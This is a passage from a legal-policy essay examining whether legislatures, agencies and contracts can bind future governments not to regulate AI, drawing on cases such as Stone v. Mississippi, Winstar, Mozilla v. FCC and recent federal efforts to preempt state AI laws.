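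Levinson says Madison never explained why such an arrangement would itself last, and suggests why procedures and institutions might be harder to change than particular policies. The Federal Reserve, which Posner and Vermeule cite, is an example. Congress could tell it tomorrow to tolerate high inflation, but politicians who tamper with the institution do themselves great political damage. By this reasoning, a promise not to regulate AI would last longer if Congress gave the decision to a body inclined to leave AI alone. But that body would also be slow to react if AI turned out to be dangerous.

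### The lottery that Mississippi chartered and then banned

A legislature can also make its promise to a particular company, in a charter or contract. In February 1867 Mississippi chartered the Mississippi Agricultural, Educational, and Manufacturing Aid Society, which was a lottery company despite its name. The society paid the state $5,000 for a university and agreed to pay $1,000 a year plus half a percent of its ticket receipts, in return for the right to operate for twenty-five years.

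The next year a convention wrote a new state constitution that banned all lotteries, including those with charters. The voters ratified it in 1869, and in 1870 the legislature passed a law to enforce the ban. The company kept operating, and in 1874 the attorney general went to court to close it. The state admitted that the company had followed every term of its charter.

The company had a respectable argument, because the federal Constitution forbids states from passing laws "impairing the obligation of contracts" and the Supreme Court had treated a charter as a contract in the Dartmouth College case. Oxford University Press's *Louisiana State Lottery Co. v. Fitzpatrick* describes how a federal judge in Louisiana had recently used the same clause to protect another lottery from repeal.

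In 1880 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company in *Stone v. Mississippi*. Chief Justice Waite agreed that the charter clearly granted twenty-five years of business, but held that the legislature had no power to make such a grant. "No legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals," he wrote. He reasoned that the people entrust officials with the power to govern, and that officials may use their own judgment while in office but can't sell the judgment of their successors.

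Waite distinguished this power from taxation. The Court had allowed states to sell exemptions from some taxes, because taxes pay for government and are not part of governing itself. Health and morals need continuous supervision, since nobody can foresee what they will require. The company therefore had only a license, which the state could withdraw "whether it be paid for or not". In an 1897 Kentucky case, the Court held that a lottery grant was not a contract, and that anyone who acquired rights under such a grant did so subject to its withdrawal.

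Under *Stone*, safety is the hardest subject on which to bind a successor, and the reasoning applies more strongly to AI than to lotteries. Mississippi had prohibited lotteries from 1822 until 1867, so it knew what it was chartering. A legislature that promised ten years without AI safety rules would know little about what it was agreeing to tolerate, and the people at risk would have no part in the agreement.

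The boundary isn't always clear, as Waite admitted. A state could probably bind itself to charge an AI company a lower property tax on its data centers, but it could not bind itself never to make the company test whether its models can help with biological weapons. A promise not to regulate the company's backup generators is harder to classify, because it affects both the company's costs and the air its neighbors breathe.

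### Paying for a broken promise

The federal government has sometimes had to pay when a new law broke its contracts. The leading case, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), arose from the collapse of American savings banks, known as thrifts, in the 1980s. A federal fund insured their deposits. Officials estimated that closing all the insolvent thrifts would cost about $15.8 billion, more than the fund had.

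The regulator therefore looked for buyers. Thrifts that owed more than they owned were hard to sell, so the regulator offered buyers favorable accounting, as Murphy (2001) explains in *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand*. Suppose a healthy thrift had $100 million in assets and $92 million in deposits, and therefore $8 million of capital. It took over a failing thrift with $90 million in assets and $100 million in deposits. The combined thrift had $190 million in assets and owed depositors $192 million, so it was insolvent by $2 million. The regulator let the buyer record the failing thrift's $10 million shortfall as an asset called supervisory goodwill. On paper, the combined thrift still had $8 million of capital, and it could write off the goodwill over thirty or forty years.

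This was forbearance on a large scale. The government avoided having to pay depositors immediately, and the buyers got time to restore their finances through earnings.

In 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, which restricted the use of goodwill as capital and required thrifts to phase it out much sooner. The thrift in the example would have been $2 million short once its goodwill no longer counted. Some real thrifts found new investors, but many failed, according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*. Three of the buyers sued the government for breach of contract.

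The government's main defense was the unmistakability doctrine, under which courts read a contract as giving up a sovereign power, such as the power to make laws, only if it does so in unmistakable terms. The Charles River Bridge ruling, which read an ambiguous charter in the state's favor, rested on a similar idea. The contracts with the thrifts contained no clear promise that Congress would not change the capital rules.

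The government had three other defenses. It said the regulator needed express authority from Congress to bind the government in this way. It also said that some sovereign powers can't be given up at all, which was the principle of *Stone*, and that it shouldn't have to pay when a law passed for the whole public happens to interfere with its own contracts.

Seven of the nine justices rejected all four defenses, giving their reasons in three opinions. As Murphy summarizes the result, the government had kept its power to change the law, but not the power to do so without paying damages. The buyers wanted money and weren't asking a court to strike down the 1989 act or exempt them from it. On this reading, the government had acted like an insurer, agreeing to bear the cost if the rules changed. Justice Souter's leading opinion also denied that the act was the kind of general law that excuses the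 government, because much of the act's effect was to release the government from its own promises.

Posner and Vermeule place the case under the Constitution's Contracts Clause, but that clause restrains only the states. The federal government lost under ordinary contract law. A company that contracts with the federal government therefore needs no constitutional right to collect damages, but it can't use the clause to have a federal statute struck down.

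Collecting the damages was slow and uncertain. Murphy counted 120 similar cases with claims of $20 to $30 billion. Five years after *Winstar*, only fifteen had ended, nine of them in dismissal. Courts had trouble deciding how much the thrifts had lost. An appeals court threw out one $909 million award as speculative and told the trial judge to work out what the thrift had spent relying on the promise, but in another case the same court let a thrift try to prove its lost profits.

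The last of these cases reached a final stage in 2015. Anchor Savings Bank had sold assets at fire-sale prices to meet the new capital rules. Jones Day's *Anchor obtains additional damages stemming from savings and loan crisis of 1980's* (2015) reports that the award to Anchor, by then owned by JPMorgan Chase, came to $419.6 million. The award came twenty-six years after Congress broke the promise made in the 1980s, but that promise never kept the 1989 act from applying.

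### Contracts and property as a way around the rule

Contracts thus let a government do indirectly part of what the rule against entrenchment forbids. Posner and Vermeule use this point to argue against the rule's defenders. They see little difference in principle between requiring a later legislature to find money to escape a contract and requiring it to find votes to escape an entrenched law.

Serkin (2011) is more cautious in *Public Entrenchment through Private Law*, observing that local governments have become skilled at making commitments through contracts and property transfers. A city short of money can sell an asset where it might once have borrowed, leaving later councils without it. It can also give a developer lasting rights to build, so a later council can't simply change the plan.

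The traditional way for a government to get out of a commitment is eminent domain, the power to take private property and pay for it. Serkin observes that courts and state legislatures have restricted this power in recent years, while cities have found more ways to bind themselves. Serkin's test for a commitment is whether people gain more by relying on it than the public loses in flexibility. A thirty-year lease on a parking lot might pass easily. A promise not to regulate a technology that changes every few months would have to attract a lot of investment to make up for the lost flexibility.

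### What investors get when they bargain with states

Foreign investors have long faced the same problem, especially in mining and energy, where a company spends billions before it earns anything. Many ask for a stabilization clause, in which the state promises that later changes in the law won't apply to the project, or that it will compensate the investor if they do. Peru goes further and offers investors separate legal stability agreements, which fix certain rules, mainly on income tax, for ten years. Private arbitrators usually decide disputes, so the state doesn't rule on whether it kept its own promise.

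*Kuwait v. Aminoil* (1982) tested whether such a promise binds a government. In 1948 the ruler of Kuwait gave Aminoil, an American oil company, a sixty-year concession. He promised not to annul it by legislation or any other act, except on grounds named in the contract. In 1977 Kuwait ended the concession by decree and took over the company's operations, and the two sides agreed to arbitrate.

Two of the three arbitrators held that the takeover was lawful. They accepted that a state might promise not to nationalize a company, but thought such a serious limit on its powers would have to be explicit and last for a fairly short time. A general promise not to annul the concession for sixty years wasn't enough. Their reasoning is close to the unmistakability doctrine, although the tribunal wasn't applying American law. The third arbitrator, Gerald Fitzmaurice, thought the promise did rule out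 the takeover.

Kuwait still had to pay Aminoil. The tribunal valued the company's business at about $206 million as of 1977 and subtracted about $123 million that the company owed. Interest and an allowance for inflation raised the remaining $83 million to an award of $179,750,764.

A government may also have to compensate an investor under a stability agreement for a much smaller change. In 2008 a tribunal ordered Peru to pay Duke Energy about $18.4 million plus interest because the tax authority had departed from an earlier reading of a tax law covered by the company's agreement.

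Only some of these clauses exempt health and safety rules. Under the agreements they signed for an oil pipeline from Baku to the Mediterranean, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey could have had to compensate the pipeline's owners for the cost of new environmental and safety laws. Amnesty International objected, and in 2003 the owners undertook not to use the agreements against reasonable health, safety, environmental and human rights rules that met international standards. The states had not secured this exemption when they negotiated the agreements.

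Investors usually get no compensation for losses caused by a good-faith safety rule unless the government specifically promised not to adopt one. Methanex, a Canadian company, claimed about $970 million from the United States after California banned a gasoline additive that had polluted its groundwater. A tribunal rejected the claim in 2005, reasoning that a government owes no compensation for a fair, general rule with a public purpose unless it had specifically promised the investor not to adopt such rules. An AI company that builds data centers abroad therefore has good reason to ask for that promise, though the host country has good reason to exclude safety rules from it.

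### A ten-year promise to an AI developer

Suppose a federal agency signs a contract with an AI developer. The developer will build a large data center and let government scientists test its models. In return, the government promises that the developer will face no new safety rules for ten years. In the fourth year, the tests show that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen. Congress then passes a law that forbids developers to release such models without an outside inspection.

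The developer could not get a court to block the law, because a contract can't override a later statute. Even if an earlier Congress had approved the promise by statute, the rule against entrenchment would let a later Congress override it. The developer would have to submit to the inspection or keep its model off the market.

Whether the developer could collect damages would depend heavily on the contract's wording. Suppose it reads, "The United States will adopt no new safety rules for this company until 2036." The government would argue that this sells the power to protect the public, which *Stone* forbids, and that the developer never had more than a revocable license. The developer would answer that it wants only money, as the thrifts did. *Winstar* gives it a decent argument, but that case was about accounting for banks, and a court might well hesitate to make the public pay for protection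 against a pathogen. The government could add that the new law applies to all developers and wasn't written to escape one contract.

A different clause would be much safer for the developer: "If new safety rules raise this company's costs before 2036, the United States will pay the increase." This leaves Congress free to legislate and makes clear who bears the cost. But an agency couldn't normally sign it alone, because federal law generally bars agencies from promising open-ended payments without authority from Congress. A careful Congress would cap the payment and exempt rules that respond to a serious danger, though each added exemption would make the promise worth less to the developer.

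Suppose the inspections cost the developer $50 million a year for the remaining six years. The cost clause would entitle it to $300 million, but because the clause covers only costs, it would not cover the $2 billion in profits that the developer might claim it lost when the inspections delayed its model. The developer could seek those profits under the broader promise, although the thrifts' experience suggests that a court would want solid proof of what an untested product would have earned.

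In the publishing game, the size of the penalty determined how grave a danger had to be before the government regulated. Here the developer's losses would set the penalty. Congress would willingly pay $300 million to prevent an epidemic, but it might tolerate a lesser danger to avoid paying. The penalty would also grow with the company, since a safety rule that costs a small developer very little could cost a large one billions. The promise would therefore discourage regulation most where a dangerous model would reach the most people.

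Taxpayers would probably pay the damages. In the thrift cases, as the Justice Department's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* determined, the money came first from what remained of the old insurance fund, and the Treasury backed the fund. No such fund exists for AI, so the Treasury would ordinarily pay a judgment from the start. The officials who signed the contract would owe nothing, and most would probably have left office by the time a court set the amount.

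## Whether a decision not to regulate can stop others from regulating

Although Congress can't bind later Congresses, it can bind the states, because federal law overrides conflicting state law for as long as the federal law is in force. Congress normally does this by making rules or by forbidding the states to make them. Some federal agencies have claimed that they can do it by declining to regulate, which is called preemption by non-regulation. On this theory, a state law that regulates what an agency has chosen to leave alone conflicts with federal policy and is overridden. If the theory is right, an agency could free AI developers from state safety laws without writing a rule and without a vote in Congress.

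### How federal inaction affects state law

The theory's main support in the Supreme Court is a sentence in *Arkansas Electric* (1983). Arkansas wanted to regulate the wholesale prices that a rural power cooperative charged its members. The Federal Power Commission had decided in 1967 that it had no jurisdiction over such cooperatives, and the cooperative argued that federal law kept the states out too. The Court agreed that a federal decision to forgo regulation can amount to an "authoritative federal determination that the area is best left unregulated", and that such a decision displaces state law as fully as a rule would. It still ruled for Arkansas, because the Commission had concluded only that Congress hadn't given it the job of regulating cooperatives, not that nobody should regulate them.

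Labor law has an example of such a determination. In 1976 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from ordering union members to end a refusal to work overtime during contract talks. Federal law neither protected nor prohibited the tactic. But Congress had regulated strikes and bargaining in detail, and the Court concluded that it had deliberately left this kind of pressure unregulated so that neither side could turn to the state for help.

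Five years after *Arkansas Electric*, the Court made clear that federal inaction alone doesn't preempt state law. Federal price controls on oil had ended in 1981, and Puerto Rico later restricted what gasoline wholesalers could charge. Oil companies argued that Congress had chosen a free market. In *Isla Petroleum* (1988), Justice Scalia replied for a unanimous Court that federal law can't preempt anything "in vacuo", without a text that preempts it. Congress had let its controls lapse, which left no federal law for Puerto Rico to contradict. If deliberate inaction were enough, Congress could bar the states from a subject just by debating a bill and rejecting it. Scalia allowed that a broad federal scheme might leave a gap on purpose, as in the labor case, and that preemption then comes from "inaction joined with action".

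*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) concerned an agency that had the power to regulate and had carefully considered using it. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat, and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker under Illinois law for not fitting a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards and decided in 1990 not to require them. The company argued that this decision protected it from the lawsuit, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Coast Guard had found that the accident data did not adequately support a requirement and that no guard suited every boat. These were good reasons not to impose a national requirement, but they didn't imply that states had to allow boats without guards.

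To stop states from regulating, an agency therefore needs both power over the subject and a decision that nobody should regulate it. Suppose a federal agency with power over AI models studied outside inspections for a year and announced that the evidence didn't yet justify requiring them. Under *Sprietsma*, New York could probably still require them. It might not be able to if the agency found that inspections were dangerous, for instance because inspectors could leak a model's weights, and concluded that no developer should have to admit inspectors. The agency would need evidence about inspections to make that finding, but it could decide to wait just because it knew very little.

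### How Congress deregulated the airlines

Congress can avoid these questions by writing the answer into a statute. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to control which routes U.S. airlines flew between states and what they charged. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out that control, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The act also barred the states from enforcing laws relating to airlines' rates, routes or services. The Supreme Court explained in 1992 that this kept the states from undoing federal deregulation with their own regulations.

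The 1992 case, *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, was about fare advertising. The national association of state attorneys general had adopted guidelines for it, and several states threatened to enforce them through their ordinary consumer protection laws. The Court held that the 1978 act forbade this. Three years later, the Court let members of a frequent flyer program sue American Airlines for breaking its contract with them, but not for violating Illinois's consumer fraud law.

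Supporters of a ban on state AI rules often argue that general laws against fraud and unsafe products would still protect people. The airline cases show that this depends on how the ban is worded. A clause that covered every state law "relating to" AI could remove much of that protection unless Congress exempted general laws.

The 1978 act was also about prices and competition, not safety. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its power to certify aircraft and pilots and to ground planes, so when the states lost control, a federal regulator was already overseeing the main physical dangers of flying. Some bills in Congress would similarly suspend state AI laws for a few years, but AI has no equivalent regulator.

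### Forbearance under the Communications Act

Congress can also let an agency decide which rules to drop. In the 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service and broadcasting, wanted to spare new telephone companies from rules meant for the Bell monopoly. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the FCC lacked the authority to make it optional for long-distance companies to file their prices, because Congress had let the agency "modify" that duty, which didn't include abolishing it.

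Congress gave it that authority in 1996, in section 10 of the Communications Act. The FCC must forbear from applying a provision of the act, or one of its own rules, to a telecommunications company or service if it finds that three conditions hold:

- Enforcement isn't necessary to keep prices and practices just, reasonable and free from unreasonable discrimination.
- Enforcement isn't necessary to protect consumers.
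- Forbearance is consistent with the public interest, including any benefit to competition.

If the FCC doesn't deny a company's petition for forbearance within a year, or within a further 90 days if it extends the deadline, the law treats the petition as granted. This happened in March 2006, when four commissioners split evenly over Verizon's request about broadband services for businesses. The request took effect, and a federal appeals court later held that it had nothing to review because the agency hadn't acted. A deadlock ordinarily doesn't commit a government to anything, but this one relieved Verizon of legal duties because Congress had decided in advance that a failure to deny a petition would have that effect.

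Under section 10(e), once the FCC forbears from a provision of the Communications Act, state commissions may not keep applying it. This matters because state commissions help carry out parts of the act, such as the terms on which telephone companies connect their networks. But section 10(e) doesn't mention the states' own laws, so it is much narrower than the clause in the airline act.

Forbearance isn't permanent either. A later FCC can reverse it if the agency gives adequate reasons, which a court can review. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld one grant in 2009 but observed that the agency could revisit its decision as markets, technology or policy changed. A telephone company can therefore cite the formal decision in court, but it has no guarantee that later commissioners will keep it.

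Spiwak, in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, stresses that the power to forbear from regulating doesn't give an agency the power to preempt state law. The FCC blurred the two in 2015, when it tried to preempt Tennessee and North Carolina laws that restricted the expansion of city-owned internet providers in Chattanooga and Wilson. It relied on section 706 of the 1996 act, which requires it to encourage broadband through measures that include forbearance but doesn't mention preemption. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for the states because Congress hadn't clearly given the FCC power to override how a state governs its own cities. The judges didn't dispute that more broadband would benefit the public, but that had no bearing on whether the FCC had the power.

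### Preemption by non-regulation

As internet services spread, the FCC found it cumbersome to forbear from one provision at a time, and a later commission could undo the work. It therefore turned to classifying services under the Communications Act. Title II covers telecommunications services such as ordinary telephone calls. Their providers are common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms. "Information services", which store or process information, fall under Title I and are exempt from those duties. If the FCC classified a new service as an information service, Title II would never apply to it, and the agency would have nothing to forbear from.

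In the Pulver Order of 2004, the FCC considered Free World Dialup, an early internet calling service that no state had yet seriously tried to regulate. It declared that state public utility rules "would almost certainly pose a conflict with our policy of nonregulation". It pointed out that Congress had declared in 1996 that the internet should remain "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". It also argued that calls within one state could not practically be separated from calls across the country, and that a tiny company would otherwise face more than fifty sets of rules. In a footnote, the FCC kept open the possibility of regulating such services itself when its other duties required it.

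Minnesota tried to regulate Vonage, which sold telephone service over the internet, as a telephone company. The FCC blocked the state without deciding whether Vonage offered a telecommunications service or an information service. In *Minnesota Public Utilities Commission v. FCC* (2007), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FCC's decision. The court relied mainly on an older doctrine that lets the FCC override state rules when it can't separate a service's local and interstate parts and the state rules interfere with valid federal policy. But it added that any state regulation of an information service conflicts with the FCC's policy of leaving such services unregulated.

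That remark became the basis of a ruling in *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018). Minnesota wanted to regulate the cable company Charter's internet telephone service. The FCC still hadn't classified the service, so the Eighth Circuit itself classified it as an information service. The court held that federal policy therefore displaced the state's rules, even though the FCC had never decided that Charter's service should be free of state regulation.

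The Supreme Court declined to hear Minnesota's appeal in *Lipschultz v. Charter* in 2019, but Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote separately that he doubted an agency's policy, "let alone a policy of nonregulation", counts as law under the Supremacy Clause. He argued that such a policy probably isn't a final decision, because it doesn't determine anyone's rights or duties. Even a final decision, in his view, would preempt state law only if it followed from a statute that both houses of Congress had passed and sent to the president. Otherwise the executive branch could make law by doing nothing, and judges would have to guess what the inaction meant.

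Thomas's opinion isn't binding, and the Court hasn't taken up the question since. But his objection is serious. Congress must pass a bill to displace state law, and an agency must follow a public procedure to issue most binding rules. An agency that could displace state law by inaction would avoid both requirements.

### An agency that disclaims its power

The largest test came from the dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers shouldn't block or slow lawful traffic or sell priority. In 2015 the FCC placed broadband under Title II and adopted strict net neutrality rules. In 2018, under new leadership, it released an order that moved broadband back to Title I, repealed most of the rules, and barred states from adopting the repealed rules or stricter ones.

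In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit let the FCC deregulate broadband but struck down its general ban on state rules. The FCC's main powers come from the parts of the Communications Act on telephone, radio and cable services. Title I by itself only lets the agency do what it needs to carry out duties set elsewhere in the act. The FCC had argued that Title II didn't apply to broadband and that section 706 gave it no power to regulate. After that, it couldn't name another source of authority that allowed it to overrule the states.

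The FCC cited the 1996 declaration in favor of an unfettered internet, but the court read this as a statement of policy that gave the agency no power. Nor could the FCC rely on the doctrine about inseparable local and interstate services, which applies only where the agency already has authority. The FCC also argued that it would be odd if forbearance limited the states under section 10(e) while a decision that Title II didn't apply at all left them free to regulate. The majority rejected this argument because section 10(e) is part of the scheme for telecommunications services, and the FCC had just removed broadband from that scheme.

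Judge Stephen Williams dissented on this point. The Supreme Court had allowed the FCC to choose between the two titles, and Williams thought the power to choose deregulation must include the power to make it effective. An internet provider can't easily run its network one way in California and another way in Nevada, so on the majority's view the strictest state could set policy for the whole country. Frazier makes the same argument about state rules on training AI models. Williams was probably right about the practical effect, and Congress in 1996 is unlikely to have wanted the states to write national internet policy. But when Congress wanted to give the FCC power over state law, it did so in the statute, as in section 10(e) and in section 253, which covers barriers to entering the telecommunications business, and it wrote nothing similar for information services.

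Under the majority's ruling, the FCC or a company could still argue that a particular state law conflicted with the 2018 order if the law actually undermined it. Internet providers made this argument against California's 2018 net neutrality law. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to block the law, reasoning that a federal agency's decision not to regulate can displace state law only if the agency has the power to regulate.

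New York's law went further by requiring internet providers to offer low-income households broadband for $15 a month, or a faster service for $20. The FCC had never wanted to set broadband prices. But in *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York ruled that the FCC couldn't stop the state from setting these prices because it had no power to set them itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December. AT&T then stopped offering its wireless home internet service in New York, the kind of result that opponents of state rules worry about.

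These decisions are hard to reconcile with *Lange*. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reported that a cable industry group still wants the FCC to stop states from regulating broadband prices. The FCC moved broadband back under Title II in 2024, but a federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that this misread the statute. Courts now decide for themselves what such a statute means, so a later FCC can't easily reclaim the power. Non-regulation of broadband has thus become fairly binding on the FCC, but it has left states free to regulate.

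In Schelling's examples, a person makes a promise credible by giving up the freedom to break it. Under *Mozilla*, an agency that gives up its power to regulate may reassure companies about its own future conduct, but it can no longer stop the states from regulating. To do that, it has to keep the power even if it doesn't use it.

Suppose Congress created an AI commission that could require tests for dangerous abilities, and let it excuse small models from them. If the statute also barred states from testing any model the commission had excused, the exemption would bind New York and California. The commission could end the exemption as soon as small models became dangerous. This arrangement would be much safer than one in which the commission had renounced its power, but less attractive to a developer who wanted a permanent exemption.

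### The attempt to displace state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to remove state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department was to list the problematic laws. The White House said it wouldn't target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. The order also asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law against deception overrides state AI laws.

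The president can give these instructions, but they don't add to the powers that Congress has given each agency. Withholding a grant doesn't displace state law either, because a state willing to lose the money can keep its rules.

The FCC had begun asking about state AI rules before the order. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration asked the FCC to examine whether those rules interfered with the agency's work. That September, in an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks, the FCC asked whether state or local limits on AI were "effectively prohibiting" telecommunications service. The phrase echoes section 253, which lets the FCC preempt state laws that keep companies from offering such service.

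Six days after the executive order, 23 attorneys general from both parties, including those of Tennessee and Utah, responded in Arizona, California and other states' *Reply Comments of the States* (2025). They argued that AI is an information service, which the FCC has no authority to regulate, because a chatbot generates and transforms information, whereas telecommunications carries a user's information unchanged. *Mozilla* held that where the agency can't regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The attorneys general also thought it implausible that laws on deepfakes or rent-setting software stop anyone from running a telephone network. They warned that because the FCC hadn't defined AI, preemption could be read broadly enough to bar a state court from disciplining a lawyer whose AI-written brief cited invented cases.

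The attorneys general have a much stronger legal case. Even Spiwak, who wants a single national framework, thinks the FCC is highly unlikely to succeed in preempting state AI laws. Spiwak also warns that the attempt could greatly expand the agency's powers. To show that it can preempt these laws, the FCC would first have to claim authority over AI. If a court agreed, the next FCC could use that authority to regulate AI developers, which is the opposite of what the administration wants.

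The FTC is in a better position, since Congress has given it power over unfair and deceptive business practices, including those that involve AI. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC asked in July 2026 for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict with federal rules. The FTC is relying on an existing federal ban on deception, so this isn't quite preemption by non-regulation. It would also have to show a real conflict, such as a state requiring a company to deceive its customers, and a company can usually avoid discriminating without misleading anyone. A policy statement would also face Justice Thomas's objection that an agency's policy isn't law. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its AI Act, the FTC's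 main example.

The Justice Department can't preempt state laws either. It can only ask a court to rule them invalid. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January 9 memo from the attorney general, created the unit that would bring these lawsuits. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, one ground for them would be that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument is difficult after the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from other states.

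In April, the Justice Department made its first move against a state AI law by joining a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that this was the only state AI law that the executive order had singled out. The department argued that the law denied people equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended discrimination and exempted some efforts to increase diversity. It didn't argue preemption, and its announcement didn't mention the task force, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* observed. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notice to consumers. EPIC complained that the state had removed important safety and testing requirements. A lawsuit can add to the pressure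 on a state to weaken its law even without a ruling on whether it must.

Since August 2026, Minnesota has banned AI tools that let users create fake nude images of real people, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued, Minnesota defended the law in court, and the Justice Department filed a statement in the case. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the department took no side on whether the judge should suspend the law. The department did argue that the law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. But going further than federal law isn't enough for preemption. The husband in *Sprietsma* also wanted more safety than the federal government required, and his claim was not preempted.

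The judge let Minnesota enforce the ban while the case continued, finding that xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms favored the state (order quoted in Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*). The Eighth Circuit also decided *Lange*, so it would be a natural place to argue that federal non-regulation of AI displaces state law. But xAI reportedly claims that the ban violates free speech. If the company wins on that ground, Congress couldn't pass the same ban either, and the case wouldn't settle anything about preemption.

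In November the Justice Department folded the task force into a larger group that also prosecutes AI crimes (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). At the end of the month, the industry was still waiting for a court to rule on the federal government's preemption theories. State legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in the year before. One of those Republicans, Doug Fiefia of Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In early December, Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law that could settle which rules the states may make.

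## Promises not to punish: non-enforcement policies and safe harbours

Under a non-enforcement policy, an official promises not to punish people for breaking a law that remains in force. A successor can usually withdraw that promise. A legislature can instead write the promise into a statute as a safe harbour, which protects anyone who meets its conditions. A company may not notice the difference until a new official wants to punish it for something it has already done.

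### Why courts seldom review a choice not to enforce

In the early 1980s, prisoners on death row in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the drugs the states planned to use to execute them. They argued that nobody had tested the drugs for this purpose, and that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review such a refusal.

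The Court's main reason was that an agency can't pursue every violation and knows better than a judge which cases it would win and which deserve its limited staff. The Court also noted that a refusal to act doesn't usually use the government's power against anybody's liberty or property, and that it resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, which American law has long left to the executive branch.

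Congress can overcome the presumption by telling an agency when to act. One labor statute required that the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate complaints about union elections and sue if there was probable cause, so courts could review a refusal to sue. The Supreme Court also left open whether courts could review a general policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its duties. Justice Brennan added that the ruling didn't cover an agency that refuses to enforce its own valid regulation. Justice Marshall would have let courts review refusals to enforce, while giving agencies plenty of room to set priorities.

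The prisoners wanted enforcement, not new rules. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that judges can review an agency's refusal to make rules, though only deferentially. An agency with power over AI would therefore have to give lawful reasons for rejecting a petition for safety rules. But if it had rules and quietly declined to enforce them against one developer, a court would probably not review that decision.

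### Marijuana under a memo and under a statute

The federal government has promised leniency over marijuana in two different ways, which makes for a useful comparison. Voters in Colorado and Washington legalized recreational marijuana in 2012, but selling it remained a federal crime. In *Guidance Regarding Marijuana Enforcement*, Deputy Attorney General Cole (2013) told federal prosecutors to concentrate on eight kinds of harm, including sales to minors, violence and shipments to states where the drug was illegal, according to Harris Sliwoski's *Cole Memo (II)*. A shop that followed state law and avoided these harms could expect prosecutors to leave it alone.

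Price argues in *Reliance on Nonenforcement* that the memo, though it guaranteed nothing, effectively invited many people without legal training to take serious legal risks. American courts have rarely protected people who act on such an invitation. If they did, a president could cancel a statute by encouraging people to break it. The Constitution requires the president to execute the laws faithfully, which rules out the power to suspend laws that English monarchs once claimed. Price concludes that officials may overlook violations that have already happened but can't excuse future ones.

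Courts have made a narrow exception where officials said the conduct was legal, rather than that they wouldn't prosecute it. In 1965 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a protest leader because the police had told the demonstrators they could stand where they did.

Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the Cole memo on January 4, 2018. Prosecutors could then charge a recreational marijuana business even for sales it had made while the memo was in effect. They mostly didn't, and Sessions's successor, William Barr, said at a Senate hearing in 2019 that he wouldn't go after companies that had relied on the memo. The promise was fairly reliable only because officials chose to keep it.

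Medical marijuana had stronger protection. In December 2014 Congress attached a condition, called a rider, to a spending law. It barred the Justice Department from using its money to prevent states from "implementing their own State laws" on medical marijuana. The department kept prosecuting growers and sellers, arguing that the rider only stopped it from suing the states themselves. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously rejected this argument in ten cases from California and Washington. As Reason's *9th Circuit Says Feds May Not Prosecute State-Legal Medical Marijuana Suppliers* explained, defendants could have a hearing to show that state law had authorized what they did. In *United States v. Pisarski* (2020), the same court upheld an order blocking further spending on a prosecution even though the defendants had pleaded guilty to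 a federal marijuana conspiracy, because they had strictly complied with state law.

Sessions could withdraw the memo but not the rider. The rider lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it, though, so Congress has to keep renewing it. The rider also leaves the criminal law unchanged. The judges in *McIntosh* warned that if Congress restored the money, prosecutors, who generally have five years to bring a case, could charge people for what they had done while the rider was in force.

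Congress could use the same device for AI by forbidding the Federal Trade Commission to spend money on cases against developers that publish their safety tests. A developer could ask a court to enforce the ban against a hostile commissioner. But Congress would have to renew the ban every year, and a single lapse might expose the developer to cases over several years of past conduct.

### The TikTok letters

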